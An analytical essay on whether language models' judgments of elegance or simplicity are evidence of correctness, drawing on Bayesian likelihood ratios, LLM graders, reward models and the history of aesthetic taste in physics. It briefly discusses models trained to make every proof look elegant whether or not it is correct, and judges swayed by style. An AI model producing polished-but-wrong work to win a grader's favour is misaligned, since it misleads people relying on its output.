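# Can AI models' judgments of elegance and simplicity serve as evidence of correctness?

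## What would it mean for elegance to be evidence of correctness?

Scientists and mathematicians have long praised theories and proofs as elegant, beautiful or simple, and many have taken these qualities as a reason to believe them. Philosophers of science still argue over whether they should. The same question now arises for large language models, which write and grade proofs and arguments in bulk. Whether a model's judgment that an argument is elegant should make anyone more confident in the argument depends on how often elegance and correctness occur together, and on what in the text leads the model to make that judgment.

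Suppose a reader has two machine-written proofs of the same theorem and cannot check either. The reader shows both to a language model, which calls one elegant and the other laborious. Should the reader now trust the elegant proof more, and if so, how much more?

In spring 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, was in roughly this position. He gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro a 60-year-old problem of Paul Erdős about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The model returned "what looked like a right solution", as Price put it in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The solution was correct. Jared Lichtman, a Stanford mathematician who had earlier got stuck on the same problem, called it a "Book Proof", according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics*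 (2026). Erdős used that name for an argument so compact and elegant that God would have written it down. But Lichtman also told Scientific American that the model's raw output was "quite poor" and that it took an expert to work out what it meant. An amateur, who sees mostly the write-up, could therefore miss the elegance of the idea.

### Elegance, beauty and simplicity

To call a piece of work elegant is to judge that it achieves much by economical, fitting or surprising means, and mathematicians disagree about which proofs are elegant. Beauty is a broader term, since a physicist may find a theory beautiful for its symmetry without considering its economy. Aesthetic judgment is broader still. In *The aesthetics of theory selection and the logics of art*, O’Loughlin and McCallum point out that a critic can assess an artwork without asking whether it is beautiful. They argue that coherence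 and fruitfulness, which scientists also want in a theory, are closer to what critics look for than simplicity is.

O'Loughlin and McCallum also lay out the possible views of what aesthetic criteria do in science. On one view, "elegant" is ornament and carries no information about truth. On another, it is a disguised way of saying "likely to be true", so it is as reliable as the speaker's estimates of what is true. They themselves hold that some of these judgments are genuinely aesthetic and still belong in the choice of theories, because science has goals besides truth. That view leaves open whether an elegant theory is more likely to be true.

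Simplicity is economy of some stated kind, which we can often count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* distinguishes the number of kinds of entity a theory postulates from the number and conciseness of its basic principles. There is often a trade-off between the two. When astronomers postulated Neptune, which was then unobserved, they added a planet but avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. The entry uses "elegance" to mean conciseness of principles, which is much narrower than the everyday judgment that something is elegant.

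Statisticians usually measure simplicity by counting adjustable parameters, the numbers in a model that are fitted to data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two, and a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², has three. Counting parameters is different from counting entities. A circular orbit has fewer parameters than an elliptical one, but a theory of circular orbits doesn't contain fewer planets. Another measure is description length, the number of symbols needed to write a hypothesis in some fixed language. This measure depends on the language, because a hypothesis that is short in one language can be long in another.

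Counting steps is a natural way to measure a proof's simplicity, but it leaves out how hard each step is. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) measure conciseness by having a model shorten a proof as far as it can without changing the logic, then dividing the original word count by the new one. They separately score how far a proof avoids tedious calculation and how easy its ideas are to follow. A proof that checks four hundred cases may need no clever idea, and a half-page proof may rely on a theorem that few readers know. Henri Poincaré, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simplicity*, complained that people call simple whatever their habits make easy to understand. A grader who calls a proof "simple" without explaining why could mean that it is short, avoids tedious calculation, or is easy to follow, perhaps only because it is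 familiar.

### What counts as correct

Strictly speaking, a scientific theory is correct if it is true. But the philosopher Malcolm Forster, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that predictive accuracy is a different goal from probable truth and that scientists mostly care about accuracy. Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler hypothesis when other things are equal, has a related ambiguity. It may be advice about what to believe, or only about which hypothesis to work with for now. A simple hypothesis is easier to use and quicker to test, which is reason enough to start with it. Only the advice about belief treats simplicity as evidence, and that advice is much harder to defend. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, says that simple theories have obvious aesthetic and practical appeal, but that it is puzzling how simplicity can be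 a guide to truth.

A proof is correct if it is valid and complete, meaning that every step follows and no step is missing. David Hilbert made this exact about a century ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives a version of his definition in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Mathematicians rarely write proofs this way. They leave gaps that a trained colleague could fill, and an error in a gap can go unnoticed for years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. A computer generally does this checking.

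An informal argument, such as one in a policy memo or philosophy paper, is correct if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Premises can support a conclusion more or less strongly, and no program can determine whether they are true by examining the text. Readers are therefore most tempted to judge arguments like these by how good they look.

### Evidence as a ratio

Some feature of a piece of work is evidence that the work is correct if correct work shows the feature more often than incorrect work does. The measure is the likelihood ratio:

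likelihood ratio = (share of correct items with the feature) ÷ (share of incorrect items with the feature)

In medical testing, the likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains. The feature counts in favour of correctness if the ratio is above one, is irrelevant if it is exactly one, and counts against correctness if it is below one. Multiplying the odds of correctness before seeing the feature by this ratio gives the odds after seeing it.

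Suppose that 30% of the proof drafts a model produces are correct, and that 60% of the correct drafts look elegant, against 40% of the incorrect ones. The figures are invented, but they are not outlandish. Out of 100 drafts:

| | Looks elegant | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 28 | 42 | 70 |
| Total | 46 | 54 | 100 |

A draft that looks elegant is correct with probability 0.18/0.46, or about 39%, while one that doesn't is correct with probability 0.12/0.54, or about 22%. The first figure also follows from multiplying the prior odds of 3 to 7 by a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which gives odds of 9 to 14. Elegance is therefore evidence of correctness in this example, although most elegant drafts are still wrong.

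If the reader's two proofs are independent draws from this pool and exactly one is known to be correct, the elegant one has about a 69% chance of being the correct one. Without that knowledge, the most likely outcome by a clear margin, at 47%, is that both are wrong. A grader's comparison can therefore help the reader choose between the proofs, but it doesn't establish whether the preferred one should be believed.

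Strong evidence for a claim can still leave it improbable. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older at the start of 2000 multiplies the odds that the person died that year by about ten. The probability of death rises only to 8%, because it started below 1%.

Every number in the calculation depends on the pool of drafts. If 90% of drafts were correct and the other rates stayed the same, an elegant draft would be correct 93% of the time. The likelihood ratio can change too. Petrov and colleagues found that models which fail to solve a problem often produce "elegant-looking but incorrect proofs", so they compared the quality of proofs only where both were correct. If 75% of incorrect drafts looked elegant rather than 40%, the ratio would fall to 0.8, and a reader should trust an elegant draft less than an average one.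 *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that some models' incorrect proofs tend to be much shorter than correct ones and other models' much longer, so whether brevity counts for or against a proof depends on which model wrote it.

Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, takes four accounts of why positing fewer entities is a virtue in empirical theories and applies each to two philosophical disputes. None carries over naturally, and Huemer concludes that this kind of simplicity has no evidential value in typical philosophical contexts.

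Elegance adds no evidence once a proof has been completely checked. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most prominent open question in mathematics, found while working with Anthropic's model Claude. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that attempts to get a readable version out of Claude ran to over 250,000 pages. Alpöge published only the formal proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One number theorist called it "gorgeous", while Alpöge thought a written-out version would be unreadable slop. Neither opinion affected the verdict. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by the next day dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved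 the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. A check that never passes an incorrect proof has an infinite likelihood ratio, so a further factor of 1.5 from elegance adds nothing.

But a formal check supports a theorem only if the code states that theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, notes that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. A sign error has since invalidated three of the papers without code. Looking at AI results more widely, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that none with a Lean certificate had yet needed retraction, while several without one had. Aaronson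 also expects mathematicians to remain unsatisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves. That is a good reason to want an elegant proof of a theorem already known to be true, but not a reason to treat elegance as evidence of correctness.

### Machines as judges

Most proofs, and nearly all theories and arguments, come with no such check. Increasingly they come with a machine's opinion instead.

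A model grader, or LLM judge, is a language model used to score an answer, a proof, some code or an argument, or to pick the better of two. It follows written instructions, sometimes with a reference answer, and writes a verdict. Petrov and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to grade solutions to 382 competition problems. It compared each final answer with the known one, then looked for steps that did not follow from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On 200 random solutions, this procedure was right 93.5% of the time, according to a stronger model's judgments with the disagreements settled by hand. The same grader also chose which of two correct solutions was easier to follow, which is closer to a question of taste. One known weakness of graders is style bias, in which presentation changes the score even though the content stays the same.

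To train a reward model, developers first have raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. The developers then train a network to give each answer a score, r, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The formula has no term for correctness, so the score will track correctness if raters can tell right answers from wrong ones and care about the difference. Raters who go by polish will instead produce a model that gives polished answers higher scores.

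Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to train the model that produces the answers. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the answering model's internal weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. After many rounds, the model produces more of what people, or the reward model standing in for them, rate highly.

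Whether a model's judgment that something is elegant should change anyone's mind therefore depends on whether elegance correlates with truth, whether the model can detect elegance, and whether the correlation survives once developers train models to produce elegance. The first is only an assumption in the invented table. The history of science and the mathematics of simplicity both bear on whether that assumption is fair.

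An unreliable judge of elegance weakens whatever link there is between the label "elegant" and correctness. If 60% of correct drafts and 40% of incorrect ones really are elegant, as before, a judge might apply the label to 80% of elegant drafts and 30% of inelegant ones, whether or not they are correct. It would then label 60% of correct drafts and 50% of incorrect ones as elegant. The likelihood ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.2, and a draft with the label is correct about 34% of the time, only slightly more than the reader's initial 30%. That figure would be lower still if the judge's mistakes favoured incorrect drafts, for example because it mistakes confident prose for elegance and failed proofs happen to be confident.

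Training can then change the pool of drafts. A model trained to write elegant-looking proofs can learn to find better proofs, which would raise the share of correct drafts. It can also learn to make every draft look elegant, whether or not it is correct. If 95% of correct drafts and 95% of incorrect drafts look elegant, the likelihood ratio is one, and an elegant draft has the same 30% chance of being correct as any other draft.

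## Has a sense of beauty led scientists to true theories?

Physicists have claimed more often than other scientists that beautiful theories tend to be true, and some spent years working on that assumption. If elegance and correctness go together, the link should be easiest to see in the history of physics.

### What physicists have claimed

Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum theory, wrote in *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (1963) that "beauty in one's equations" matters more than their agreement with experiment. People usually quote this line alone, but the fuller passage, which the Mathematical Association of America reprints, adds that the physicist must also have "really a sound insight".

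Dirac drew his moral from a story about Erwin Schrödinger. Schrödinger first found a wave equation for the electron that was consistent with Einstein's special relativity, saw that it gave wrong answers for hydrogen, and published a cruder equation instead. Dirac thought Schrödinger could have published months earlier if he had been more confident, since a mismatch with experiment may come from a minor feature that later work will supply, in this case the electron's spin. But the story also supports the opposite moral, because the equation Schrödinger held back describes particles without spin. It is not the right equation for the electron, and the hydrogen data were a good reason to doubt it.

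Albert Einstein was more guarded in public. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford, he said "the supreme goal of all theory" was to make its basic elements as simple and as few as possible without giving up "a single datum of experience" (as quoted on the quotations site WIST). But he could be less careful about the data. When a measured bending of light differed from general relativity's prediction by up to ten per cent, he replied that the theory's main significance lay in simplifying the basis of physics and not in "the verification of little effects" (quoted in McAllister, 1989, *Truth and Beauty in Scientific Reason*).

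Werner Heisenberg recalled telling Einstein in 1926 that when nature leads us to mathematical forms of great simplicity and beauty, we cannot help thinking "that they reveal a genuine feature of nature". The Nobel Prize-winning physicist Steven Weinberg had a more specific quality in mind, which he called rigidity or inevitability. For example, Newton's gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but a physicist could change the exponent from 2 to 2.01 without making Newtonian mechanics inconsistent. The same change would violate the basic assumptions of general relativity. *Beauty Leads to Truth* (Fu, 2025) discusses this example and notes that Weinberg found rigidity hard to define precisely.

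These remarks conflate two uses of beauty. It can guide discovery by helping a physicist decide what to try next, or it can serve as a reason for belief by raising the physicist's confidence in a theory that has already been proposed. Dirac said that Schrödinger reached wave mechanics by looking for a beautiful generalisation of Louis de Broglie's ideas, while Heisenberg reached quantum mechanics by keeping close to measurements of spectra. The two theories proved equivalent. So beauty was a good guide in that case, though evidently not the only one, and neither man needed to believe the result before testing it.

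Dirac treated a theory's beauty as a reason to believe it. He said general relativity was so beautiful that it had to be substantially correct, even if a well-confirmed conflict with observation had appeared. He also refused to accept quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons, although its predictions matched experiment to within a few parts per million. He told the physicist Freeman Dyson in 1950 that he might have thought the new ideas correct "if they had not been so ugly".

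The two uses aren't completely separate. Fu points out that anyone who says beauty leads scientists toward correct guesses is already saying that beautiful guesses are more likely to be true. But a guide to discovery can be useful even if it usually fails, as long as the failures take little time or money and someone checks the guesses.

McAllister (1996), in *Beauty and Revolution in Science*, argues that nature's symmetry is no reason to expect a true theory to be symmetrical, and therefore beautiful, because that inference confuses theories with the things they describe. A true theory of snowflakes would describe their sixfold symmetry but would not need to have that symmetry itself. The reasoning is also circular, because physicists believe that electric and magnetic phenomena have certain deep symmetries largely because James Clerk Maxwell's equations imply it. They cannot cite those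 symmetries as independent support for the equations.

### A taste learned from success

McAllister's own explanation, the aesthetic induction, is that scientists come to find beautiful whatever features their successful theories have had. A scientific community first tests theories in ways that don't depend on taste, by checking that they agree with the data and are internally consistent. Anyone who wants theories to fit the world will require both, and needs no historical record to justify either requirement. The community finds that some theories do well on these tests.

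It then notices what else the successful theories have in common. They may all be easy to picture, or have a particular symmetry, or allow a mechanical model. McAllister supposes that the community gives each such feature P a weight W_P in its taste, in proportion to the empirical success E_P that it credits to the theories with that feature:

W_P ∝ E_P

Scientists like a new theory more if it has features with high weights. They rarely do any of this deliberately. They find the theory attractive and expect it to work.

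Because E_P covers a whole set of theories, one new result barely changes it. As a rough stand-in for McAllister's measure, suppose E_P is the share of theories with the feature that have succeeded, and that 15 out of 20 (75%) have. If the next three all fail, the share falls only to 15 out of 23 (65%), so the community still likes the feature a good deal.

In quiet periods this lag does no harm, because each successful theory resembles the last and scientists' taste favours theories that fit the data. The lag becomes a problem when the theories that fit best have unfamiliar features. Some scientists then keep the taste they have learned, while others abandon it and follow the data. McAllister identifies a scientific revolution with this abandonment of the older taste. In the dispute over quantum theory, Einstein and Max Planck still preferred theories that were deterministic and could be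 visualised, while Niels Bohr gave up that preference. Eventually the gap in performance becomes too large for the holdouts to ignore, and scientists begin to count the new theory's features as merits in their own right.

Mechanical models went through the whole cycle. They had served physicists well since Newton, and by 1884 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, was saying that to understand a subject in physics, one had to be able to make a mechanical model of it. Physicists built increasingly intricate models of electromagnetism out of imaginary wheels, rods and springs. Maxwell, who had built one, eventually settled for the equations alone.

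The reception of Johannes Kepler's ellipses fits the account even better. Astronomers around 1600 regarded the circle as the proper path for a heavenly body and the ellipse as an imperfect circle. Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, had written to him in 1599 that planetary orbits must be built only from circular motions. Kepler also liked circles, but he tested one curve after another against Tycho's data for Mars. On a scale where the average radius was 152,350, a circle was too wide at the sides by 800 or 900, and an oval was too narrow by about 400. An ellipse lying between the two fitted the data.

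In 1607 the astronomer David Fabricius told Kepler that abolishing circular motion seemed "the more absurd the more profoundly I think about it". He asked whether Kepler could keep the circle and correct it with a small extra one. Peter Crüger, a professor of mathematics at Danzig, still rejected Kepler's hypotheses in 1624. Three years later Kepler published the *Rudolphine Tables*, which let astronomers check his predictions easily. By 1629 Crüger was studying the theory behind them and wrote, "I am no longer repelled by the elliptical form of the planetary orbits". Galileo never accepted elliptical orbits. His 1632 dialogue presented only the systems of Ptolemy and Copernicus, both built on circles.

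Three centuries later, the ellipse was judged more favorably. In an essay on Kepler (printed just before *Maxwell's Influence on the Evolution of the Idea of Physical Reality* in a collection of his writings), Einstein listed it with the straight line and the circle among the simplest conceivable forms of regularity.

If McAllister is right, a trained sense of beauty summarizes what has worked so far, so it has some value. A physicist who feels that a theory looks wrong may be responding to decades of results that no one has written down as a rule. But the feeling is informative about a new subject only to the extent that lessons from the old one carry over. It will be least reliable where the familiar kinds of theory have stopped working and new data are scarce, which is where physicists most want its help. A language model trained to predict which papers scientists will cite would learn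 a similar summary.

McAllister offers a modest defense of scientists' habit of adjusting their taste to the past success of theories. If some feature does go with success in the long run, scientists will find it this way at least as surely as by any other method, and if there is no such feature, no method would find one. He doubts that they have found one yet, because the benefit of choosing theories by it would then be much more obvious. Fu objects that while a community waits to learn whether a feature is reliable, its taste can send research in the wrong direction. The Kepler case shows that it can also delay acceptance of a better theory.

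### Can a learned taste point towards the truth?

Theo Kuipers thinks that it can, under a strict condition, and gives a proof. Kuipers, in *Beauty, a Road to the Truth?*, treats a theory as the set of situations that it allows. Let T be the set of situations that are really possible in nature, and let X and Y be two theories. Y is at least as close to the truth as X if

- every really possible situation that X allows, Y allows too; and
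- every impossible situation that Y allows, X allows too.

So a better theory gains real possibilities or loses false ones, without slipping back on either count.

A feature of a theory, in Kuipers's sense, is a property shared by every situation that the theory allows. For example, symmetry about some line is a feature of a theory if every orbit it allows is symmetrical about some line. Kuipers shows that the second condition above holds exactly when Y has every feature that X shares with the truth. To see why, suppose that Y allows some impossible situation s that X rules out. Then "not being s" is a feature of both X and the truth, but not of Y.

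Now suppose that the truth has some feature B that scientists find beautiful, and that theory Y has B but theory X does not. X then cannot be closer to the truth than Y, because it lacks a feature that Y shares with the truth. Y isn't necessarily closer either, because each theory may be better in a different respect. Kuipers therefore calls beauty a modest signpost.

The proof is sound, but using it requires knowing that the truth has feature B. An astronomer in 1600 might have admired circular orbits for being circular or for being symmetrical about a line. If planets move in ellipses, their orbits have the second feature but not the first. A circle has both, so the astronomer could not have learned from admiring circles which feature to keep in the next theory.

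Kuipers acknowledges the difficulty. Scientists establish an observed fact by experiment, and a law by generalising from many such facts. They can support a claim like "the truth has feature B" only by generalising from past theories, which are far fewer and less alike than observed facts. He therefore advises giving an aesthetic advantage very little weight against success in explaining known laws. He also concedes that his argument doesn't depend on aesthetic pleasure, since any feature with an equally good record would serve as equally good evidence, even if nobody found it beautiful.

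Another problem, raised by the philosopher Ulianov Montano, is that some tastes don't follow success at all. For centuries mathematicians have used proofs by cases, in which they split a problem into separate possibilities and check each one. Leibniz, Euler and Gauss all got important results this way, so by McAllister's account the method should have become better liked, but mathematicians still dislike it. The 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, under which four colours are enough for any flat map, involved checking almost 2,000 cases and remains a stock example of ugly mathematics. Montano calls such fixed likes and dislikes historical constants, and counts the love of simplicity among them.

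Simplicity is the weaker of these examples, because scientists have kept the word while changing what they mean by it. Copernicus wanted fewer geometrical devices. John Dalton, a founder of atomic chemistry, assumed that elements combine in the simplest numerical ratios, and so gave water a formula equivalent to HO. In 1914 Einstein and Planck disagreed about whether the simplest physics would treat accelerated or unaccelerated motion as basic. A taste for simplicity could therefore change to match whichever theories succeed while appearing to stay the same. This explanation doesn't work for proofs by cases, because neither the method nor the dislike of it has changed.

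Montano revises the aesthetic induction by treating it as a change in feeling rather than a form of inference. Experience can reshape emotional responses, but human biology limits how far and how fast, so some tastes change easily and others hardly at all. This weakens the case for trusting beauty, because only tastes that follow success carry information about past success. If a taste fixed by biology agreed with the truth, the agreement would need another explanation, such as a formal argument that simpler hypotheses are more probable.

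### General relativity and the Dirac equation

The two most famous successes are real. Einstein began from asymmetries that bothered him. Moving a magnet past a wire produces the same current as moving the wire past the magnet. Classical physics explained the two cases differently, although only the relative motion made any observable difference. Special relativity removed the asymmetry in 1905. General relativity, completed ten years later, was meant to remove absolute acceleration as well, so that physicists could describe all motion as relative to other bodies.

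The principle that all motion is relative attracted Einstein and led him to general relativity, but McAllister points out that the finished theory largely fails to satisfy it. Einstein's taste was a good guide to discovery, but anyone who accepted the theory because it made all motion relative would have held a true belief for a bad reason. Within a few years, physicists had better reasons to accept it, since it accounted for an old anomaly in Mercury's orbit and predicted how much the sun would bend starlight.

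Einstein spent about three decades of his later career looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. His biographer Abraham Pais called the search "purely a quest for harmony", and Einstein described one of his own attempts as "very beautiful but dubious". He never found a successful theory, although the same sense of beauty had earlier helped lead him to general relativity.

Dirac's equation of 1928 combined quantum mechanics with special relativity for the electron. Farmelo (2002), in *Through perfect balance we find universal beauty*, traces it to Dirac's "quasi-religious conviction" that the fundamental equations of the universe are beautiful. The equation was a major success because the electron's spin followed from the mathematics without Dirac having to put it in. But it also had unwanted solutions with negative energy. Dirac at first suggested that these corresponded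 to the proton, which would have reduced all known matter to a single kind of particle. This elegant idea was wrong because the new particle had to have the same mass as the electron, and a proton is about 1,800 times heavier. In 1931 Dirac instead proposed an unknown particle, the positron, which Carl Anderson found in 1932. Accounts that present the equation as a victory for beauty tend to omit Dirac's mistake about the proton.

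Quantum electrodynamics is more direct evidence against Dirac's taste. He thought the theory too ugly to be true because its calculations produced infinite quantities, which physicists removed by a procedure called renormalisation. He was right that the procedure lacked a good justification at the time. Physicists later found a better justification, and the theory has become one of the most accurately tested in science.

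### Supersymmetry and the Large Hadron Collider

The largest recent test of taste in physics concerned a property called naturalness. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, contains a particle called the Higgs boson. Roughly speaking, its measured mass is the result of adding two quantities:

(measured mass)² = (bare mass)² + quantum corrections

The bare mass is a free parameter, and the corrections come from the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles. If the Standard Model holds up to the extremely high energies where gravity becomes important, the corrections are enormous. The bare mass and the corrections would then have to cancel to around thirty digits and leave a small remainder. The theory allows this, but most physicists found it hard to believe and called such a coincidence unnatural.

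In 1988 Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice proposed measuring the problem by how much a predicted quantity changes when an underlying parameter changes by one per cent. They treated a change of more than about ten per cent as a sign of trouble.

Supersymmetry would solve this problem by giving every known particle a partner whose contribution to the corrections has the opposite sign, so that the large terms cancel automatically. The cancellation works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs boson, which would put them within reach of the Large Hadron Collider. Many theorists expected to see them there. Experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, but they searched for the partners through the rest of the decade and did not find them.

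In her 2018 book *Lost in Math*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued that standards of beauty had led her field astray. As Fu summarises her diagnosis, experimental tests now take so long that theorists have to work without new data, so they use aesthetic criteria to choose between theories. She also attacked the reasoning behind naturalness. Physicists can't call a near-cancellation improbable without specifying how likely the possible values of the parameters were. They usually treat all values within some range as about equally likely, but they have observed only one set of values, and nothing in the theory or the data supplies the distribution.

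Defenders of naturalness reply that it is not a matter of taste, because it concerns how physics at very short distances affects physics at larger ones. They also point to work from 1974 that physicists now cite as a success for naturalness. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark from the behaviour of particles called kaons, a few months before experimenters discovered particles that contain it. Defenders add that supersymmetry may still be true with heavier partner particles, and that theorists without data have to choose their problems somehow.

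The charm quark is the strongest of these replies, because the estimate came before the discovery. But it is only one case, and physicists classified it as a success for naturalness only later. The suggestion of heavier partners resembles Dirac's advice not to be discouraged by a mismatch. It may be right, but the heavier the partners are, the less they help explain the Higgs mass, which was a large part of the reason for expecting them. The need to choose problems somehow justifies working on natural theories, but not the confidence with which many people expected the collider to confirm them.

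I think Hossenfelder's criticism therefore succeeds against naturalness as a ground for belief, and is weaker against it as a guide to discovery.

The collider result counts against one prediction that the taste for naturalness supported, but a single case, whether a failure or a success, is little evidence of how reliable naturalness is in general.

### Why a list of successes proves little

Anyone who wants to show that beauty is a sign of truth can tell the stories of general relativity and the Dirac equation. The rosy version of the record depends on leaving out three other kinds of theory. McAllister's books and papers mention enough examples to fill in all four:

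| | Succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Admired as beautiful | General relativity; the double helix of DNA | Kelvin's vortex atom; steady-state cosmology |
| Disliked as ugly | Kepler's ellipses; quantum electrodynamics | Heisenberg's nonlinear spinor theory |

The vortex atom theory held that atoms are whirls in the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. The physicist Oliver Lodge found it so beautiful that he almost dared to say "it deserves to be true". Steady-state cosmology held that the universe has always looked much as it does now. Dennis Sciama called it very beautiful while admitting that it seriously conflicted with observation. Heisenberg tried to derive all particles from one equation in his spinor theory. Dirac rejected the theory for lacking mathematical beauty, and in that case his taste led him to the right conclusion.

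A table of examples shows that every combination of beauty and success occurs, but not how often. To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need the shares of successful and failed theories that scientists found beautiful. If physicists had admired 20 out of 100 successful theories and 400 out of 2,000 failures, both shares would be 20%, so the ratio would be one and beauty would not be evidence of success. A historian could still write a book of true stories about the 20 beautiful successes, while most of the 400 beautiful failures would be in old notebooks and forgotten journals.

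Scientists also use taste to decide which theories to develop. If nine in ten of the theories they test are beautiful, about nine in ten of the successes will be too, even if beauty makes no difference to a theory's chance of success. Ugly theories that would have succeeded are missing from the record of successes because nobody developed them.

If success makes a theory's features attractive, as McAllister holds, people who look back at successful theories will find them beautiful whether or not anyone did at the start. Kuipers connects this with the mere-exposure effect, the psychological finding that people often come to like things more after repeated exposure. In an informal test, he showed an audience of 30 the opening sequence of a television series. Of those who had rarely or never seen the programme, 40% found the sequence particularly beautiful, compared with 80% of those who had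 seen it several times. This is weak evidence, because people who disliked the sequence may have stopped watching the series. Fu cites an experiment in which people who repeatedly saw bad paintings came to like them less, which suggests that exposure alone isn't enough to make people like something.

People also rewrite successful theories, and the later version is usually the one they admire. Einstein gave an example from Newton's theory of gravity. Newton assumed the inverse-square law, and could equally have assumed another power of the distance. A later version starts from a gravitational potential that obeys Laplace's equation, a standard equation for fields in empty space. The simplest solution that is the same in all directions is proportional to 1/r, where r is the distance. The force is the potential's rate of change, so it is proportional to 1/r², and the law now looks inevitable.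 But mathematicians did this work because Newton's theory had succeeded, and few people do as much for a theory that has failed.

A fair count would therefore need judgments of beauty that scientists recorded before the theories were tested, for theories that failed as well as those that succeeded. None of the philosophers in this debate offers such a count.

### Ugliness as a warning

Fu tries to defend the link between beauty and truth by arguing that ugliness is a sign of falsehood. For Fu, the relevant kind of ugliness is inconsistency, where a theory implies both a statement and its denial. Weinberg once worked out a slightly nonlinear alternative to quantum mechanics. Experiments found no sign of the effects it predicted, but that didn't trouble him much, since the effects might have been too small to detect. He was more disappointed that the theory would have allowed instantaneous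 signals over large distances, which special relativity forbids.

Fu argues that the usual reasons for thinking an inconsistent theory cannot be true are circular or incomplete. One reason is that in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, which would make an inconsistent theory useless. But logicians have built systems in which this doesn't happen, and physicists have worked with inconsistent theories. Bohr's 1913 model of the atom used classical physics for the electron's orbit while denying the classical result that an orbiting electron must radiate energy and spiral inwards, yet it predicted the spectrum of hydrogen. Another reason is that nobody has observed a contradiction in nature, but this doesn't help because a contradiction is a property of descriptions.

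Fu accepts a historical justification. Inconsistent theories have done less well than the consistent theories that replaced them, as Bohr's model did less well than quantum mechanics, so scientists may expect the same in future. Like McAllister's argument, this is an induction over theories, but it concerns internal consistency, which is more plausibly a reliable feature. Fu regards the induction as aesthetic because physicists seem to find a mismatch between a theory's framework and its content ugly. McAllister would classify it differently, since he counts internal consistency among the basic tests that need no historical support.

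Whichever label is used, the historical argument doesn't show that consistency is why the later theories did better. Theories usually do better than the ones they replace, whatever their features, because their inventors have more data and can learn from earlier mistakes. To show that consistency made the difference, one would have to compare these cases with others in which one consistent theory replaced another. Fu gives a few examples and leaves it to critics to challenge the general claim.

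Even so, this is the most defensible version of the idea that beauty is connected with truth, and it is much narrower than what Dirac believed. It doesn't support treating the qualities that physicists most often praise as signs of truth. Fu interprets both rigidity and naturalness as high degrees of consistency, but explicitly declines to say that more consistent theories are more likely to be true. And although a contradiction counts heavily against a theory, consistency is only slight evidence for it, because a great many false theories are consistent too.

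## Why might a simpler hypothesis be more likely to be true?

Nobody has counted how often beautiful theories turn out to be true. Simplicity is easier to study because, once someone has defined it, its link with truth becomes partly a mathematical question. Philosophers and statisticians have built several formal arguments for Occam's razor. Some are arguments that the simpler hypothesis is more probable, and others only that it will predict better or that preferring it is a good policy.

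*Ockham's Razor* (Sober, 2026) treats the razor as a family of principles with different uses in different sciences. *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005) explains why a connection between simplicity and truth would be surprising. A thermometer stuck on one reading can't indicate the temperature, and a fixed preference for simple theories likewise can't indicate whether the truth is simple, because the preference stays the same however complex the truth is. Data can rule out theories that are too simple, but that doesn't explain why anyone should lean towards the simplest of the theories that remain.

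### Claiming less

The most secure argument comes from a basic rule of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make it more probable, because A is true in every case where A and B are both true. For example, it is at least as probable that a fox took the hens as that a fox took them and came in through the hedge.

John Stuart Mill used similar reasoning when he said there is no point in explaining an event by A and B when A is enough. Sober calls this a razor of silence, because someone who asserts only A takes no position on B. A razor of denial would prefer "A and not B" to "A and B", which Mill's rule does not support. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a fox took the hens, and a 90% chance that, if a fox did, it came through the hedge. Then "a fox" has a probability of 80%, "a fox, through the hedge" has 72%, and "a fox, but not through the hedge" has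 only 8%.

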